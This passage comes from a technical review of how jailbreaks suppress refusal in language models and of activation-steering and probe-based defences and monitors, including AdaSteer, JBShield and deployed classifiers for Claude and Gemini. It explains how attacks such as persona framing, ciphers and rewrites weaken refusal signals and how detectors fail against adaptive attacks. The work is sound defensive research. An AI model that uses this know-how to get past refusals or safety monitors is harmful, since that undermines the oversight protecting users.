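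The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear methods because the linear pushes used the probe's own weights. Sadeghi and Becker found that directions tuned for classification usually steer less well than a plain difference in means. A difference in means might have narrowed the gap, so the experiment does not show that the features behind jailbreaks are non-linear.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

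If jailbreaks differ this much, it may be better to explain them individually. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called LOCA. It takes a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers, then searches for the smallest set of changes to the model's activations on the jailbroken version that restores the refusal.

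LOCA uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large number of concepts, each with its own direction. The method estimates which concept, at which token, would do most to move the model's next-word prediction back towards the original refusal. It then gives that concept the strength it had in the refused request:

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{jailbreak}} - v v^{\top} h_{\text{jailbreak}} + v v^{\top} h_{\text{original}}$$

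Here $v$ is the unit vector in the concept's direction, and the change is only along $v$. LOCA then recalculates its estimates and repeats the process until the model refuses.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this took about six changes on average. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for the comparison, usually failed even after 20 changes. Other models needed about nine to twelve on average in the layers where the method worked well. In early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens within the request. By the middle layers, it had shifted towards the post-instruction tokens, which fits the idea that the refusal signal forms there.

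In one case study, a persona-type jailbreak had gotten Llama to help with an illegal purchase, and two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One change, at a post-instruction token, strengthened a concept that responds to harmful requests. The other, at a punctuation mark inside the prompt, weakened a concept that responds to harmless coding requests. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had both suppressed a harm-related signal and made the request resemble ordinary programming work. A method that detects only weakened safety signals would miss the resemblance to programming work.

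The explanation was less clear when the researchers analysed the same jailbreak in an early layer. The model refused again after five changes, but the last one strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, and the researchers suspect they misinterpreted that concept. The names of these concepts are guesses based on the text that activates them, so the interpretation of even a precise intervention can be doubtful.

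LOCA also measures success by the first token of the reply. This measure is unreliable when a jailbreak gets the model to open with a refusal and then comply, because the first token already matches that of the original refusal. In about 10% of the pairs for Llama, the jailbroken answer and the original refusal began with the same word. When Kumar and Ahuja checked complete replies for 50 jailbreaks, LOCA still prevented more of them than the earlier methods did.

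The small number of changes shows that refusal can depend on a few features of a particular prompt. This alone does not show that different jailbreaks depend on different features, because the same few concepts could appear in many explanations.

### Why vectors transfer when probes do not

The sharpest conflict in this research is over whether findings from one type of jailbreak transfer to others. Ball and colleagues took a vector from one type and found that it usually restores refusal against other types, which suggests a shared mechanism. But a probe that Kirch and colleagues trained on some attacks often fails to predict whether another will succeed, which suggests that the mechanisms are separate.

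But the steering test shows whether adding a direction restores refusal, while the probe test shows whether the signs of success are the same from one attack to the next. As with the safety pattern, steering can change a model's behavior without revealing what originally caused it. For example, Zou and colleagues found that adding a happiness direction raised a Llama 2 model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%, but this doesn't show that the model had been refusing because it lacked happiness.

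Different jailbreaks may prevent refusal in different ways, which would fit both transfer results. Persona framing might block refusal directly, while code obfuscation might hide the harm so that a refusal signal never forms. A strong enough push towards refusal would work against both, but a probe trained on persona attacks could still fail on code obfuscation because it had learned only the signs of persona attacks. Neither experiment tests this interpretation directly.

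This interpretation doesn't easily explain why the probes failed to transfer between attacks. If every successful attack left a weak refusal signal at the end of the prompt, a probe could learn to detect that signal and should then work on other attacks. Perhaps the probes relied on features of particular attacks because those features predicted success better in training. The attacks might also produce a shared effect only after the model has begun its reply. That would fit better with the rewriting attacks on Llama, which succeeded while the refusal direction was still active.

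Some of the conflict may also come from the choice of models. Ball and colleagues got their clearest results on models that were easy to jailbreak, and Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred best on the model without explicit safety training. Running both tests on the same models and attacks would remove this difference. Researchers could also check whether the projection onto the refusal direction, with no further training, predicts the success of every type of attack.

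## Defences that steer the model back towards refusal

If jailbreaks succeed by weakening one safety signal, a defence can add that signal back. Li and colleagues did this by strengthening the safety pattern, and Ball and colleagues did something similar by subtracting jailbreak vectors. But if different attacks act on different signals, the same correction will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others, so a defence has to measure each prompt's activations before changing them. Chua and colleagues addressed this problem by retraining the model rather than by steering, which leaves the weights unchanged.

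### Why one fixed push is not enough

The simplest steering defence adds the same vector to the activations on every prompt:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $v$ points towards refusal and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the model refuses whenever the projection $v \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The push has to lift a jailbroken request $h_j$ over the threshold and leave a harmless request $h_b$ at or below it, which requires

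$$\tau - v\cdot h_j \;<\; \lambda \;\le\; \tau - v\cdot h_b$$

Such a $\lambda$ exists only if the jailbroken request starts with a higher score than the harmless one, as in the two-dimensional example. A fixed $\lambda$ has to work for every pair of requests, so the lowest-scoring jailbreak would have to score above the highest-scoring harmless request.

Measurements in *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) suggest that real prompts often fail this condition. On Llama-3.1-8B, jailbroken requests from six of seven attack types were further from refusal, on average, than harmless prompts. If refusal depended only on this score, any push strong enough to stop those attacks would also make the model refuse the harmless prompts.

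Jailbreak Antidote, an earlier defence with a fixed strength, raised the average share of attacks stopped on this Llama model from 38% to 77%. The share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model answered fell only from 94% to 91%. For attacks written in less common languages, however, the share stopped fell from 67% to 44%.

### Setting the push from the prompt's position

AdaSteer chooses the strength separately for each prompt. It uses two directions, both differences in means at the last token of the prompt:

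$$d_{RD} = \mu_{\text{refused harmful}} - \mu_{\text{answered harmful}}, \qquad d_{HD} = \mu_{\text{answered harmless}} - \mu_{\text{answered harmful}}$$

The rejection direction $d_{RD}$ comes from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmful prompts. The harmfulness direction $d_{HD}$ comes from comparing answered harmful prompts with answered harmless ones and, despite its name, points towards the harmless ones. These comparisons largely separate harm from refusal, which always occurred together in Li and colleagues' data. The separation may still be imperfect, since the harmful prompts that a model answers could be the ones it represents as less harmful.

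AdaSteer then locates a new prompt on each direction, measuring from the centre of the harmful prompts that the model answers:

$$pos_{RD} = (h - \mu_{\text{answered harmful}})\cdot d_{RD}, \qquad pos_{HD} = (h - \mu_{\text{answered harmful}})\cdot d_{HD}$$

Each position sets one coefficient through a fitted line, $\lambda_r = w_r\, pos_{RD} + b_r$ and $\lambda_c = w_c\, pos_{HD} + b_c$. To fit the first line, the researchers took harmful prompts that the model answered and recorded how strong a push each one needed before the model refused. For the second, they took harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused and recorded how strong a push towards compliance each one needed. They then adjusted the lines using a small set of jailbreaks that they kept out of the final test. The model's activations become

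$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_{RD} + \lambda_c v_{HD}$$

at every layer and token. The table shows average positions and coefficients on Llama-3.1-8B, for prompts that the undefended model answered.

| Prompts | Rejection position | $\lambda_r$ | Harmfulness position | $\lambda_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| Nested rewriting | −65.1 | 0.13 | −25.6 | −0.11 |
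| Cipher | −72.2 | 0.20 | −12.8 | 0.10 |
| Harmless but sounds harmful | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary instructions | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |

The optimised suffix and the suspicious-sounding harmless prompts get the same push towards refusal, 0.08. They differ at the harmfulness position, which pushes the harmless prompts much more strongly towards compliance.

Across seven attacks, the defence raised the average share of jailbreak attempts that the model resisted from 38% to 92% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 41% to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 86% on Gemma-2-9B. For cipher attacks, the share rose from 0% on all three models to between 75% and 88%. Compliance with harmless prompts that sound harmful rose from 94.4% to 97.9% on Llama and from 86.3% to 92.8% on Gemma, but fell from 95.0% to 91.1% on Qwen. The defended models won between 48% and 50% of comparisons with the original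 models on general answer quality, where 50% means no change.

The compliance vector $v_{HD}$ is not the harmfulness direction itself. The researchers project that direction onto the rejection direction:

$$v_{HD} = d_{RD}\,\big(d_{RD}^{\top} d_{HD}\big)$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so $v_{HD}$ is a multiple of $d_{RD}$, and both pushes run along the same line even though AdaSteer uses two signals. If harmless prompts lie on the negative side of the rejection direction, as they do in the table, that number is negative and the compliance push steers the model away from refusal.

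This helps explain one of the ablation experiments, in which the researchers replaced one part of the method, $v_{HD}$, with the reversed rejection direction. The share of attacks the model resisted barely changed on Llama (from 91.9% to 92.1%), fell on Qwen (from 91.7% to 87.4%) and rose on Gemma (from 85.9% to 91.4%). The win rate for answer quality fell on all three, by 3.0 points on Llama, 0.3 on Qwen and 2.3 on Gemma. Zhao, Guo and colleagues conclude that steering along both directions is necessary. By their formula, though, the two versions differ mainly in how strongly they push the model towards compliance at each layer, so the loss of quality is better evidence that this strength needs careful calibration than that the method needs a second steering direction.

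There is stronger evidence that the compliance push itself is needed. Without it, the defended Llama still resisted 92% of attacks but answered only 74% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

### Steering only after detecting a jailbreak

AdaSteer steers the model on every prompt, at least slightly. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) first tests whether a prompt is a jailbreak and steers only if it is. It looks for two "concepts", each a direction. The toxic concept is the main direction in which harmful prompts differ from benign ones, and the jailbreak concept is the main direction in which jailbroken prompts differ from plain harmful ones.

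JBShield looks for two concepts in a model's activations. It derives the toxic concept by comparing harmful prompts with benign ones, and the jailbreak concept by comparing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful ones. For each concept, it pairs prompts from the two groups at random, subtracts their last-token activations and extracts the dominant direction from the differences. It uses the layer where the two groups are least alike. To check a new prompt, JBShield subtracts the average benign activation from the prompt's own and measures the result's cosine similarity to the toxic concept. It then does the same with the average harmful activation and the jailbreak concept. It flags the prompt only if both similarities exceed their thresholds, so it leaves plain harmful requests for the model itself to refuse.

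For a flagged prompt, JBShield adds the toxic vector and subtracts the jailbreak vector:

$$h_t' = h_t + \delta_t v_t, \qquad h_j' = h_j - \delta_j v_j$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_j$ are activations at the layers chosen for the two concepts. Each $\delta$ is the average gap between the two groups of prompts along the corresponding direction, so each shift is about as large as the difference it is meant to restore or undo. Across nine attacks and five models, average attack success fell from 61% to 2%. Detection accuracy averaged 95%, with 30 example jailbreaks used for calibration.

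Zhang and colleagues also identified the words that each direction makes more likely. On Mistral 7B, the toxic concept in plain harmful prompts corresponded to words such as "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak concept corresponded to "character" and "persona" for a role-play attack, and to "decode" for an encoding attack. This fits the view that different attacks add different things to the activations. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that models recognise toxicity inside jailbreaks, but the evidence is uneven. For handwritten jailbreaks collected online, the supposed toxic concept corresponded to words such as "understood" and "received", which have no clear connection to harm.

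*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that the defence did not withstand adaptive attacks, even after recalibration. The paper also points out that JBShield uses a separate jailbreak direction for each attack family, so the defender effectively has to know the kind of attack in advance.

Their replacement detector, Representation Trajectory Verification, needs no example jailbreaks. It measures cosine similarity with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 scores for each prompt. It then asks how unusual this set of scores is, using the Mahalanobis distance:

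$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of 15 scores, $\mu$ is the average list for a reference group, and $\Sigma$ describes how the scores in that group vary together. A deviation adds more to the distance if the group rarely varies in that way. The detector computes the prompt's distance to harmless prompts and to plain harmful prompts, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is large. It can therefore flag a prompt with a middling refusal score at every layer, because neither group produces that combination of scores.

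On Llama-3-8B, the only model tested, the detector caught every example of five standard attack types and 88% of optimised suffixes. It caught only 58% of model-driven rewrites, where JBShield's accuracy was 77%. Derya and Sunar attribute this to the natural wording of the rewrites, which leaves their scores close to those of harmless prompts. Some rewrites could also be missed because the detector treats a jailbreak as normal if its scores match those of a plain harmful request. Chua and colleagues found refusal still active on rewritten prompts in a newer Llama. The detector doesn't stop the jailbreaks it finds, so it would need a steering step or a block to do that.

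### Comparing a prompt with a safer version of itself

All these methods compare a new prompt with averages over other prompts. Two designs from 2026 build a reference from the prompt itself.

*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates three safe variants of each prompt, which keep its topic but ask for something harmless, such as an analysis of the risks. It compares the prompt's activation with those of the variants and intervenes only if the prompt's activation departs from them. It then steers the model towards either a refusal or a helpful, harmless answer.

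On Llama-3-8B, the defence cut the share of 2,416 jailbreak prompts that got past refusal from 41.6% to 1.6%. It also cut the share of harmless prompts wrongly blocked from 30.3% to 22.1%, while ordinary steering along a safety direction raised it to 33.5%. Intervening on every prompt stopped all the attacks but also blocked every harmless prompt. The full system also uses keyword rules to construct some variants and extra cues to recognise suspicious formatting and multi-turn attacks, so activations alone may not account for the improvement. It still blocked 48% of the harmless prompts in the hardest test set.

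The other design is for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, found that even a blank image can make such a model more likely to answer a harmful text request. They run the request with and without its image and take the difference in activation, $\Delta h$. Their jailbreak direction $d$ is the unit vector from the average refused request to the average successful jailbreak. The defence removes the part of the image's effect that lies along this direction:

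$$h' = h - (\Delta h \cdot d)\,d \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{\Delta h \cdot d}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert} > 0.2$$

Comparing the prompt with and without its image shows how much the image changed the model's internal representation, so the size of the correction needs no separate tuning. On one set of explicitly harmful requests, the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 84.9% to 12.4%, while scores on three tests of ordinary use barely changed. When only the image carried the harmful meaning, the defence was weaker on this model, reducing the success rate from 67.0% to 35.3%, probably because the text alone is then a poor example of a request the model would refuse. The method does nothing against text-only jailbreaks, and it was tested only on models of up to 19 billion parameters.

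### Damage to nearby harmless requests

Researchers report that these defences have small side effects, but the measured effects depend on which harmless prompts they test. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which a model had given a harmful answer. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 similar but harmless prompts. Half of the harmless prompts keep the original's structure, and the other half reuse its harmful words in an innocent context.

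The tests covered AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and steering by a fixed amount. AlphaSteer learns steering strengths under constraints meant to preserve ordinary behaviour. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the second is the percentage of similar but harmless prompts not refused.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
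| None | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| Fixed push | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

Adapting the push to the prompt helps. On Gemma, AdaSteer refused about as many harmful prompts as the fixed push while leaving three times as many harmless neighbours unrefused. But on Llama 3.1 8B, it wrongly refused about a third of the neighbours. Its developers reported almost 98% compliance on the same model, using standard tests of harmless requests that sound suspicious. The test could have contributed to the gap, because the neighbours are closer to specific harmful prompts, and so could the settings, because Canesse and colleagues tuned the method themselves.

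General benchmarks such as MMLU can miss an increase in refusals of harmless prompts. One method steers the model towards refusal only when a prompt's activations match a chosen pattern. It lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by 0.07 points but increased refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones by 26 points. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer lowered MMLU accuracy more, by 2.5 to 11.9 points and 2.5 to 10.3 points respectively.

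Many of the original PatchBench prompts are direct harmful questions that the model answered without any jailbreak. The benchmark is therefore more informative about side effects than about resistance to particular types of attack.

### Activation signals in deployed systems

At least two developers have reported using activations to protect their products, but for detection, not steering. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system for Anthropic's Claude models that monitors activations without changing them. A linear probe uses activations that Claude already computes to score the exchange as Claude writes its reply. If the score is high, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

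Monitoring the reply makes sense because Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal can return once the model starts answering. The probe and the separate classifier made somewhat different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this a deployment, while the paper calls it a shadow deployment, which normally means the system runs alongside real traffic without acting on it. In about 1,700 hours of trying to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

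In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes for detecting misuse were running in user-facing versions of Gemini. They studied requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, so the researchers designed new types of probe. When probes passed only their uncertain cases to a language model, less than 10% of the total, the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did when it checked every case. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

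Detection has a practical advantage over steering. A probe leaves the exchanges it doesn't flag unchanged, and a false alarm can lead to a second check, whereas a steering method that misclassifies a harmless prompt alters the answer.
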